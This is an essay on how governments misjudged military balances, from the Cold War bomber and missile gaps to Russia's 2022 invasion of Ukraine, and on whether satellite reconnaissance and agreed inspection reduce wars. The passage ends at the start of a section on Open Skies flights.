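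Russia's forecast for its invasion of Ukraine was badly wrong. According to an account in the Taipei Times that draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, a Western intelligence service obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight, while the rest would support or grudgingly accept a takeover. American officials had concluded by October 2021 that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Yet in a publicly available poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that December, about a third of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion with weapons, and about half said they would resist in some way. Survey respondents may overstate their willingness to fight, but a careful government would have asked why its own figure was so much lower.

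The Americans and British made a similar mistake about the outcome. They had discovered the plan of attack in detail, and they assumed that it would work, at least at first. Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, visited the Pentagon in November 2021 and asked for more and better weapons, but the Americans turned him down. He compared their attitude to pitying a neighbour who has three days to live but not buying him expensive medicine. The Americans and British might have sent more weapons before the invasion if they had estimated Ukrainian resistance more accurately, though some Western officials also worried about giving Russia a pretext.

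French and Polish analysts judged the military balance more accurately but were worse at judging the danger of an invasion. The French thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues think the French were right about the cost, citing American officials who by August 2023 privately estimated 300,000 Russian casualties, including 120,000 dead. Other Europeans pointed out that if even 10% of Ukrainians resisted, that would be four million people, far too many for the force at the border to control. Piotr Krawczyk, who ran Poland's foreign intelligence agency, noticed that the troops in Belarus meant to reach Kyiv were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition. He assumed that Russia's intelligence services would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome him.

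The governments with the more accurate view of the military balance did not expect a full invasion of Ukraine, because they thought Putin shared that view. Bargaining theory would predict this, since an outside observer's knowledge of a war's likely losses cannot restrain an attacker who is unaware of them or does not mind them.

An honest estimate might well have stopped Putin's march on Kyiv, which made sense only if Ukraine was going to collapse. But Russia kept fighting for territory in the east and south after giving up that march about six weeks in, when its leaders had already seen Ukrainian resistance. This suggests that overconfidence explains the scale of the attack better than it explains Putin's willingness to use force at all. The evidence is not conclusive, because withdrawing from Ukraine altogether after such losses may have been politically harder than never invading.

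### What a view of the enemy could not correct

Of these errors, Germany's undercount of Soviet forces is the one that closer observation would most clearly have reduced, though Germany would have had to observe the reserve system as well as the army in the field. France had a stolen document that could have corrected its error about German reserves. Photographs cannot show morale, but an observer can ask people whether they would fight, as the Ukrainian pollsters did.

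Some errors about allies are easier to correct than they look. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) uses the episode to argue that states have often found easy and convincing ways to reveal their capabilities. That argument weakens the claim that governments cannot safely tell each other how strong they are. Disclosure helps less when the ally has not decided what to do.

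Governments also misjudge their own armies, so even perfect knowledge of the enemy is not enough to judge the military balance. In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was competing with his military chief for control of the armed forces, and their two sides of the government coordinated poorly. Nasser later admitted that he had gone to war with little idea how badly his forces would do. Israel destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground on 5 June, and Egypt's part in the war was effectively over a day and a half later. Krawczyk's remarks about the recruits in Belarus raise the possibility that in 2022, too, foreign analysts understood parts of an army better than its own commander-in-chief did.

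### Whether both sides can stay optimistic

Mutual optimism means that each side expects to do better by fighting than the other side's estimate would allow. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) use a dice game to explain a logical objection to the idea that such optimism causes wars. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. If either refuses, nothing happens.

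Two careful players never play, whatever they roll. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Bob is more likely to have rolled below it than above it, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he must have at least a 4, and Alice can only tie or lose. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. A player who agrees must then have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 isn't worth playing either. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and lose the fee.

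If two governments both expect to do well in a war, each should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence about its own chances. An enemy that is ready to fight probably has information that favors it, so both governments should lower their expectations until they prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay extend this result to some kinds of careless reasoning, but they also identify conditions under which poor reasoning could allow mutual optimism to lead to war.

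Slantchev and Tarar replied that the game leaves out the main difficulty of a crisis. Alice can always stop the game by refusing, but a state facing an attacker can secure peace only by offering terms that the attacker prefers to war. In their own model, where B makes an offer to A, war happens only when both sides are optimistic, and it can happen without either side being foolish.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism can exist without war. The historical cases favour Slantchev and Tarar on who can stop a war. The Soviet Union, for example, could not have kept the peace in June 1941 by announcing that it preferred to negotiate. But the cases do not fit their simple model well either, because it assumes that the dissatisfied state knows the true military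 balance, and the attackers of 1941 and 2022 often misjudged it. The states they attacked mostly did not expect an attack, so they were not confidently choosing war.

Slantchev and Tarar also consider leaders who are not fully rational. A leader who thinks his opponent cannot see the obvious truth learns nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight, because he puts it down to stupidity. Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004) suggests why such leaders might be common. He argues that people tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and that evolution favoured this habit because it helped in competition. Most of his evidence comes from a handful of cases, including the First World War and Vietnam, which he compares with Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962, crises that ended without a war between the main powers.

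A misjudged balance can also delay a war, as it did at Munich in 1938. British leaders accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia partly because they overestimated what German bombers could do to London. Murray has argued that Britain and France would have been better placed to fight then than they were a year later. If errors about strength are as common in crises that end peacefully as in those that end in war, finding an error before every war would be weak evidence that such errors cause wars.

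### What the statistics add

Statistical studies can include the crises and quiet years that histories of wars leave out, but they need a proxy for what leaders believed. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used the balance of power between two states. He combined a bargaining model with data on conflict and concluded that gaps in information are greatest when two states are nearly equal, which makes militarized conflict more likely. The result fits Blainey's claim that an even balance is dangerous. But equal states might also clash more often because neither can force the other to give way, and a government may feel quite certain about a rival of its own size.

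Bas and Schub (2016) criticise such stand-ins as imprecise and poorly suited to the theory. They also dispute the usual prediction, arguing that states tend to be cautious when the result of a war is harder to foresee. In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) used software to measure uncertainty in the language of 188 American National Intelligence Estimates. The analysts who wrote them seemed at least as uncertain about adversaries of similar strength as about unequal ones. This gives Reed's assumption modest support, though the study covers only one country's analysts.

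Schub's *Are You Certain?* comes closest to testing whether confidence leads to war. Using declassified documents from American crises during the Cold War, Schub distinguishes certainty that the evidence justified from certainty that it did not. Justified certainty made war less likely, as the optimists would expect, but unjustified certainty could make it more likely. Unjustified certainty was most common when leaders had no combat experience or made their estimates without the officials in charge of diplomacy. Russia in 2022 seems to match the second condition, since Putin hid his plan to invade from most of his inner circle until a couple of weeks before the invasion.

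Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, studied why some states are harder to assess than others, using new measures of uncertainty built from published estimates of countries' military capabilities. They attribute the difference to both states' own characteristics and their strategic surroundings. They did not measure whether the states that are hardest to assess end up in more wars.

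## The bomber gap, the missile gap and what followed their correction

The Soviet Union was exceptionally hard to assess in the early 1950s. Foreigners could not visit most of it, and the secret police caught most of the agents that the United States sent in. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, reports that the newest American maps of some regions dated from tsarist times. American analysts twice credited the Soviet Union with long-range forces it did not have, first bombers in the mid-1950s and then missiles from 1957 to 1961. Better intelligence, mostly photographs, corrected both mistakes within a few years, so historians can examine what each government did once Washington knew the truth.

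### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and then began building jet bombers that could reach the United States. Foreign observers at a Moscow air display in July 1955 thought they saw 28 of the new M-4 bombers, although by most accounts some aircraft flew past twice. The next year the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets had about 100. Many American officials believed there was a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

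The fear was dangerous because it could encourage an American first strike. President Truman's journals suggest that he seriously considered striking first during the Korean War, while the Soviet Union was still fairly weak. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, later urged the president to consider it. An inflated count of Soviet bombers made waiting look riskier than it was.

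In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a very high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. Its photographs of the main bomber bases showed no M-4s, and the CIA concluded that the Soviets were building very few. The United States was well ahead in bombers. But the flights broke international law, so Eisenhower could not show the photographs to Congress. According to Muszyński-Sulima, members doubted reassuring figures whose source they could not check and kept defence budgets high.

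### Forecasting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 14 August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a missile "gap" that would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence, then testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

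The government's main forecasts were its National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services tried to agree on a common view. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compared the forecasts with the launcher numbers that analysts eventually established. The agencies could not agree on a figure in August 1960, so the table gives the CIA's own, from its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The figure of 10–25 is an estimate of the force as it stood in September 1961.

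| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (CIA only) | 150 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| **Number later found** | **4** | **91** |

### Why the forecasts were so high

Analysts had found no working launch sites to count, so they based their estimates on factory output. The lower figures of February 1960 assumed the output of one missile plant and the higher figures assumed two. The analysts did not know whether the Soviets had ordered that many missiles, and in fact the Soviets had ordered fewer. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long and needed a huge amount of support equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about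 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. At the time, however, they took continued SS-6 test flights as a sign that many more were coming.

Some people at the CIA noticed how much evidence was missing. Roland Inlow, who ran its missile branch, estimated that building a large missile force on the forecast schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but there was no trace of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only the known test range. Air Force intelligence replied that the searchers must be missing the evidence.

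Analysts could reasonably suspect that they had missed some launchers, because U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. But this suspicion meant that no unsuccessful search could count against the forecast. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the analysts had to prove a negative, which would take photographs of every place where launchers might be.

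Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Fearon's argument suggests that states should discount a boast that a rival could make just as easily if it were false. Khrushchev's boast worked because Sputnik had made it plausible and the Americans had no way to check it.

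The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird think these interests biased the analysis, but the interests explain why the forecasts differed better than they explain why every agency's was too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, forecast 150 launchers for a date when the Soviet Union had four, and even the Army and Navy expected about 50.

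Party politics made it harder to correct the forecasts. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now based their estimates on what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they were able to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, then chaired a hearing at which Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, had to explain why the government had changed its method. The new method was sounder, but to the administration's opponents it looked like a convenient way to play down the threat in an election year. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that autumn and won.

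### How the count came right

Sislin and Caddell (2017) note in *From U-2 to CORONA* that the Soviet Union ended the U-2 flights by shooting one down in May 1960 but did not protest when a Corona satellite returned its first film that August. That one mission produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. But the pictures were coarse, and analysts could not firmly identify new ICBM complexes for another year.

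Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the Americans and British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs. After reading his report, Inlow recognised that the evidence for large-scale production and deployment "really hadn't been much". The agencies still kept their June 1961 estimate at 50 to 100 launchers, partly because one spy could be wrong.

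Photographs from that summer persuaded nearly everyone, but Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50 launchers. According to the new estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), coverage was good for just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

### What the Americans did with the news

Eisenhower resisted some of the spending his critics demanded, and the U-2 photographs probably helped him do so. But he had wanted to hold down the defence budget since taking office, so the photographs supported a view he already held. He also conceded a lot, and after Sputnik his government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

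Kennedy's government learned early that the gap was doubtful. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters so in February 1961, as McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled to WGBH, a Boston broadcaster. Kennedy still went ahead with the missile build-up. He sped up delivery of Polaris submarines, each carrying 16 nuclear missiles, and expanded production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. By 1964 the United States had more than 800 ICBMs, while the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 197 missiles that could reach American territory.

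Rivalry between the services explains part of this. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said that the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minutemen and later for 2,000. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000. When the secretary of labour, Arthur Goldberg, visited the missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to press their case with Kennedy. The corrected count may have helped McNamara refuse the larger numbers, but Gilpatric did not say so.

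The government also had a more defensible reason to keep building. The September 1961 estimate had lowered the count of current Soviet ICBMs to almost nothing, but it still concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred and could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963. McNamara explained in 1967 that he had bought missiles as insurance against what the Soviets could build, without evidence that they planned to build it. Satellites had shown how few launchers the Soviets had, but not how many they would decide to build, so the United States kept planning against Soviet production capacity after the estimate was corrected.

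President Johnson gave the best-known verdict on satellites in March 1967, in remarks in Tennessee that newspapers reported. He said that space photography was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme because it showed how many missiles the enemy had. Earlier guesses had been far off, he said, and the United States had been building things it did not need and harbouring needless fears. The admission was striking because Johnson had chaired the hostile hearing of 1960, but he was also defending an expensive space programme. By then the Air Force had installed nearly all of its 1,000 Minutemen, so the correction had relieved some of the fear but saved little money.

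Muszyński-Sulima goes further, arguing that Corona ended serious consideration of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Fear of falling behind was certainly a weaker reason to attack after 1961. But knowledge of Soviet weakness also made a successful attack easier to imagine. In early September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff sketched how a small force of American bombers might destroy most Soviet long-range weapons on the ground. Kennedy did not adopt the plan, but it is close to what Lord feared would come of transparency between unequal states.

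### Telling Moscow

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts, in which he contrasted Soviet "bluster" with "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". Kennedy had read the speech beforehand. Gilpatric later said it was meant to convince Moscow that the Americans would stand firm over Berlin and to persuade the NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces.

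Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had, but they learned that Washington knew too and was willing to say so. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the Americans of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He may have said this for effect, but a government with a few vulnerable launchers had some reason to worry once its enemy had found them.

The columnist Joseph Alsop had already published the main findings of the new estimate in the *Washington Post* before the speech, on 25 September, four days after the estimate was completed. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev dropped his year-end deadline for a German peace treaty, which had threatened Western access to Berlin. The speech therefore cannot have caused the retreat, though the earlier leak might have contributed to it.

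### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, American specialists on Soviet policy, argued in the 1960s that he was trying to make up for a strategic weakness that the Americans had exposed. This is plausible because the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, and Khrushchev planned to put 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles in Cuba. The September 1961 estimate was that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for such missiles, but from Soviet territory the missiles threatened mainly Europe. From Cuba they could hit American cities, so Khrushchev could roughly double the number of land-based missiles aimed at the United States without waiting for his new ICBMs.

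Khrushchev's memoirs offer some support, since he wrote that the missiles would protect Cuba and also equalise the balance of power. American analysts took a similar view in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), judging that the Soviets would not accept inferiority and would try to offset it without matching American numbers. But they wrote five months after the crisis, which may have shaped how they interpreted Soviet thinking.

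Khrushchev had other motives, and the wish to protect Cuba is the best documented. The United States had sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. In an estimate of September 1962, quoted by Alpha History, American analysts concluded that the Soviet military build-up on the island was mainly meant to prevent Castro's overthrow. This is weak evidence of why Khrushchev sent missiles, because the same analysts thought Moscow was unlikely to send any. He also had reason to stress Cuba's defence afterwards, since an American promise not to invade was the main gain he could show in public.

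Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says belief in the missile gap had contributed to the American deployment of missiles in Europe. If so, the original error helped cause the Cuban crisis, as its correction may also have done.

Berlin may have mattered too. Gilpatric, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, said that he had not regarded the missiles in Cuba as a major strategic move, but thought they would greatly complicate American policy in NATO and Berlin. Zelikow (2018) examines how Llewellyn Thompson, an American diplomat who knew Khrushchev well, assessed Soviet motives over Berlin and Cuba. According to a biography of Thompson that Zelikow discusses, Khrushchev saw a chance to solve all his problems at once, including Chinese criticism. If he had that many reasons, he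 might well have acted even if one of them had been missing.

Blaming the disclosure also requires separating its effect from that of Soviet inferiority. Khrushchev would have wanted more missiles within range of the United States even if Gilpatric had kept quiet, because the American lead was real and growing. But while Americans believed in his imaginary ICBMs, he could make threats without paying for real ones. Losing that bluff probably made the Cuban plan more attractive. In the simple bargaining model, a weak state that can no longer pretend to be strong accepts less. Khrushchev did retreat over Berlin, but he then tried to become stronger before the Americans noticed.

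## Whether states watched by satellite are attacked less

Soviet leaders let a summit collapse over the U-2 aircraft that photographed their missile sites, but they put up with Corona and later satellites that did the same. Because states have not fought to keep satellites out, more and more governments can watch one another from orbit. Political scientists can therefore ask whether the states that do so get into fewer serious conflicts.

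### Why Moscow put up with satellites

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had wanted to stop the flights until after a meeting of the American, Soviet, British and French leaders in Paris that month. The CIA asked for one more, and bad weather delayed it until the last day he would allow. Soviet forces captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, with his camera and film.

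On 15 May, Khrushchev gave the French president, Charles de Gaulle, his terms for joining the Paris summit, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960). The United States had to admit that it had violated Soviet sovereignty, condemn the flights, punish those responsible and promise to stop them. Khrushchev complained that the Americans had threatened nuclear war if Soviet aircraft appeared over their own country, and said that his people would lose respect for a government that negotiated in Paris while American planes flew over Moscow. De Gaulle answered that espionage was inevitable, because two countries armed with nuclear missiles would want to know as much as possible about each other.

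When the four leaders met, Eisenhower promised the flights would not resume but did not apologise, and Khrushchev walked out. During the argument de Gaulle remarked that a new Soviet satellite had just crossed France 18 times without his permission. Vernon Walters, an American officer who was in the room, recalled in *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974) that Khrushchev raised his hands and swore the satellite carried no cameras. Sislin and Caddell quote a more revealing reply that Walters does not mention, in which Khrushchev said he cared only about what flew over the Soviet Union "with a man in it". Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. Corona returned its first photographs three months later.

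Soviet leaders associated reconnaissance aircraft with the German planes that had photographed Soviet targets before the invasion of 1941. Flights over Soviet territory also broke a clear rule, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 gave every state control of its own airspace. No such rule covered orbit, and the Soviet Union had set a precedent by sending Sputnik over other countries without their permission. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the American deputy secretary of defence, noted with satisfaction that it had made orbit international. At first, the Soviets could not have enforced a ban anyway, because they could not even track the American satellites.

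Khrushchev may also have underrated what satellites could reveal. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs. He said they showed factories and aircraft but not what the factories made or what the aircraft were for, and that a state could always hide the essential information. (His remark also suggests that the first Soviet spy satellite flew by 1962, as Sislin and Caddell imply, and not in 1963, as Muszyński-Sulima says.) By May 1964 he was offering to swap photographs with President Johnson, while warning that American flights over Cuba would lead to a clash.

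In September 1963, when it already had satellites of its own, the Soviet government publicly asked the United Nations to prohibit their use for spying. An American official suspected that Moscow was withholding its approval to gain leverage in negotiations. The campaign soon faded, and Sislin and Caddell conclude that each superpower had come to believe it would gain more from open access to space than it would lose.

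In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union wrote this understanding into the first treaties of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited nuclear missiles and the defences against them. Each side would use its "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own satellites and sensors, to check that the other was complying. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, told the National War College that the phrase meant satellites and that Moscow understood this, but "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way". A second treaty, signed in 1979 but never ratified, also required some aircraft and missiles to have visible features that would help the other side tell them apart.

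### Early and Gartzke's comparison

Early and Gartzke compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, counting only militarized disputes with high casualties. These disputes were rarer when either the potential attacker or the potential target owned reconnaissance satellites, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. They were rarest when both states owned them.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke reported that states with satellites were less likely to be the target of a major attack. This held after they controlled for the power of both states, the distance between them, their alliances and any continuing rivalry. Without these controls, they might have attributed to satellites a peace that was due more to distance or an alliance.

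The finding counts against Lord's fear that a clear view of weak neighbours encourages strong states to attack them. If this were the usual effect, serious disputes should have been more common in pairs where the potential attacker had satellites, but they were less common. Weaker states may sometimes have avoided war by giving way, though, and a count of disputes does not separate those cases from ones in which neither side wanted anything from the other.

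### How open spying could prevent a war

Early and Gartzke base their explanation on the fact that satellites keep most of their value when the target knows about them. A state that has stolen a secret is tempted to attack before the target discovers the leak and closes it. A state with a satellite is under less pressure to hurry, and can openly use its advantage to demand concessions.

Satellites may also prevent wars by making surprise harder. Suppose that whichever of two states attacks first has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 60 from attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both of them 60. If satellites reduce the first attacker's chance to 55%, each expects only 45, and both would prefer an even split to attacking. Satellites can help in this way even when the two states already agree about the odds. Making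 surprise harder also gives each side less reason to strike early out of fear that the other is about to.

Cold War documents offer some support for both parts of the argument. During the Cuban missile crisis, Corona photographs of Eastern Europe showed only modest military preparations, which helped Kennedy's advisers judge that the Soviets were not getting ready for a major war. In 1964 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union was not trying to match the American nuclear arsenal, apparently because it knew the United States would detect the effort and respond. The CIA was guessing at Soviet motives, however, and the Soviets later caught up.

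The argument is weaker if a state knows that its rival has satellites but not how much they can see. Governments keep those details secret, so two sides can still disagree about how much advantage the satellites give. Weather also limits what satellites can photograph. The United States launched a Corona satellite in September 1962 to photograph Cuba, but cloud covered the island.

Satellites have become easier to attack, too. The treaties that prohibited interference with satellites bound only the states that signed them, and China had signed none when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007. The United States, India and Russia have since destroyed satellites of their own. Burdette (2025) describes a steep rise in concern that the United States would struggle to defend its allies if an enemy attacked its military satellites. If a state could disable its rival's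 satellites at the start of a war, it might regain some of the advantage of surprise, and both sides would have a new reason to strike first.

### A less general result from Lewis

The political scientist Roman Lewis studied international crises in a 2019 dissertation. According to the summary in Lewis's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), the dissertation combined United Nations records of satellites from 1957 to 2017 with a database kept by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Lewis looked separately at satellites in general and at those with military uses. Lewis has not yet published the dissertation as a book or journal article, so it has had less outside scrutiny than Early and Gartzke's paper.

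Lewis found that satellites were associated with how often crises began and how long they lasted, but that both effects depended greatly on state power and distance. This means the effect of satellites may be larger, smaller or even opposite for neighbours compared with states far apart. Early and Gartzke instead controlled for power and distance. Controlling for distance removes its own influence on conflict and leaves an average effect of satellites, which can hide large differences between kinds of pairs. The two studies are therefore compatible, but Lewis's findings make the average a less reliable guide to any particular pair.

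Lewis found no evidence that satellites affected how much violence states used once a crisis had begun. This result and Early and Gartzke's finding that serious disputes are rarer could both be true if satellites prevent some dangerous crises but have little effect on the rest. Alternatively, Lewis may have had too few crises involving satellite owners to detect a real effect, or Early and Gartzke's result may reflect something else about the states that own satellites.

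### Rich, armed and few

Very few states had reconnaissance satellites for most of the period. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only owners until China's first successful photographic satellite in 1975, and France and Israel did not launch theirs until 1995. By this count, only three pairs of states had satellites on both sides before 1995, and all three were pairs of nuclear powers. Gaddis could not separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons by studying one pair. Statisticians have only slightly more data on the pairs in which the effect of satellites was strongest.

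France and Israel also had nuclear weapons before they had satellites, although Israel does not admit to having any. The controls that Early and Gartzke list in their Lowy Institute article do not include nuclear weapons, and the usual capability ratio would not capture them either. Later satellite owners such as Japan and Germany had no nuclear weapons but were rich and under American protection. Attackers had good reasons to leave all these states alone before they launched any satellites.

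Including many pairs of states in a study does not solve this problem. There were more than 150 states in 1990, so a study of every pair would count American satellites more than 150 times for that year. If the United States avoided some wars for reasons unrelated to satellites, those reasons would affect all of those pairs. The spread of satellites also coincided with the end of the Cold War, which changed relations between many states at once.

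Rivalry creates a bias in the other direction. Lewis found that a state's security environment affected whether it acquired satellites. Japan, for example, decided to build spy satellites after North Korea fired a missile over it in August 1998, and launched the first two in 2003. If threatened states are more likely to acquire satellites, owners should have serious disputes more often than other states, even if the satellites prevent some. This bias cannot explain why Early and Gartzke found that owners had fewer serious disputes, and it may have led them to underestimate the benefit.

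Researchers could learn more by comparing the same pair of states before and after one of them acquires satellites. But few states have acquired them, and those that have often improved the rest of their armed forces in the same years. The association between satellites and fewer attacks is evidence against the view that observation usually provokes war, but it is much weaker evidence that giving satellites to a poor state without nuclear weapons would protect it.

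### Photographs for sale

Commercial imagery lets researchers study poorer states, because a government can buy photographs without owning a satellite. Images from the French SPOT system went on sale in 1986, and images sharp enough to show objects less than a metre across followed around 2000. Early and Gartzke's data include only about a decade of such sales. They wrote on the political science site Good Authority that a limited test had found evidence that commercial imagery reduces the risk of international aggression. They expected it to help states without satellites avoid large surprise attacks.

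An attacker can buy the same pictures. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, an American military paper, says that Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that France soon refused to sell it more. The refusal helped Kuwait's allies, but a supplier can also cut off a defender. In March 2025 the American government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images for several days while it pressed Ukraine to negotiate with Russia.

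Aggressors can also choose methods that are harder to photograph. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with soldiers without insignia, then supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. That April, researchers at the American Association for the Advancement of Science used commercial images to link activity at Russian bases to the Crimean campaign, contradicting Moscow's denials, but Russia had already annexed the peninsula. Early and Gartzke see such covert methods as a sign that aggressors have had to scale down their ambitions. That may be partly right, but the fighting in the east had still killed about 14,000 people by the end of 2021.

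### The invasion of Ukraine

Early and Gartzke wrote the Good Authority article in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, while Russian troops were gathering around the country. They argued that Russia could no longer take Ukraine by surprise and would need a very large invasion to succeed, and that the size and risk of such an attack "could give Putin pause". They cautioned that exposure does not always stop an aggressor, and that satellites are good at showing what an army is doing but not why.

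After Russia's retreat from Kyiv, they replied on 360info, a news service for academic research, that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as some criminals offend in front of security cameras. This is fair, because one war doesn't disprove a claim about how often states fight. But they could give the same reply after any invasion, so the theory needs a test in which failures count against it. One such test would be a study of serious disputes since 2010, when many more states could see their neighbours' armies.

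The finding was strongest for pairs of states that both owned satellites, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine does little to weaken that part. Russia had satellites, but Ukraine had only just launched one and relied on foreign governments and companies for most of its images. The invasion does more to weaken the hope that borrowed or purchased images would protect states without satellites, because few armies have ever prepared an attack while so many commercial satellites were observing them.

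Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also exposes a gap in the argument about surprise, because Russia kept some of the benefit of surprise without concealing its army. Early and Gartzke acknowledge that Putin did not try to hide the threat and used it to make demands of NATO, which led many observers to think he was bluffing.

Satellites helped Ukraine more after the invasion began than before it. The United States supplied images and other intelligence that helped Ukrainian units find and ambush Russian armoured columns, and Early and Gartzke think this contributed to Russia's defeat in the north. Other governments may now expect heavier losses if they invade a well-informed neighbour. Putin could have foreseen much of this in February 2022, but he expected that few Ukrainians would be willing to fight and carry out such ambushes.

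## Agreed inspection, from Open Skies to nuclear monitoring

A satellite can photograph an airfield without its owner's consent, but a government needs a rival's consent to fly a camera plane over its territory or inspect its factories. Some rivals have consented, under agreements that specify where inspectors may go and what they may bring. Governments have been least willing to consent when they were planning an attack or expected one, which is when other states most wanted to inspect them.

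### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

In July 1955, a year before the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union, Eisenhower proposed at a summit in Geneva that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and allow each other to photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev turned him down at the buffet that evening. The US State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes him as polite but "100 percent negative". He said the exchange would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had.

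The Open Skies offer favored the United States, because Soviet analysts could already learn a lot about the country from its newspapers and published maps. Flights over the Soviet Union might have disproved the bomber gap a year earlier, but they would also have shown the Americans how few bombers the Soviet Union had and where it kept them.

President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in May 1989. In 1991, while a larger group of states was still negotiating, Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement to allow observation flights over each other's territory. Relations between the two neighbours were uneasy. Romania had a large Hungarian minority, and Romanians and ethnic Hungarians had fought in the streets of Târgu Mureș the year before. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer 2018) reports that the two countries had to end the arrangement after they joined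 NATO, whose members had agreed not to conduct such flights over one another.

### How a flight worked

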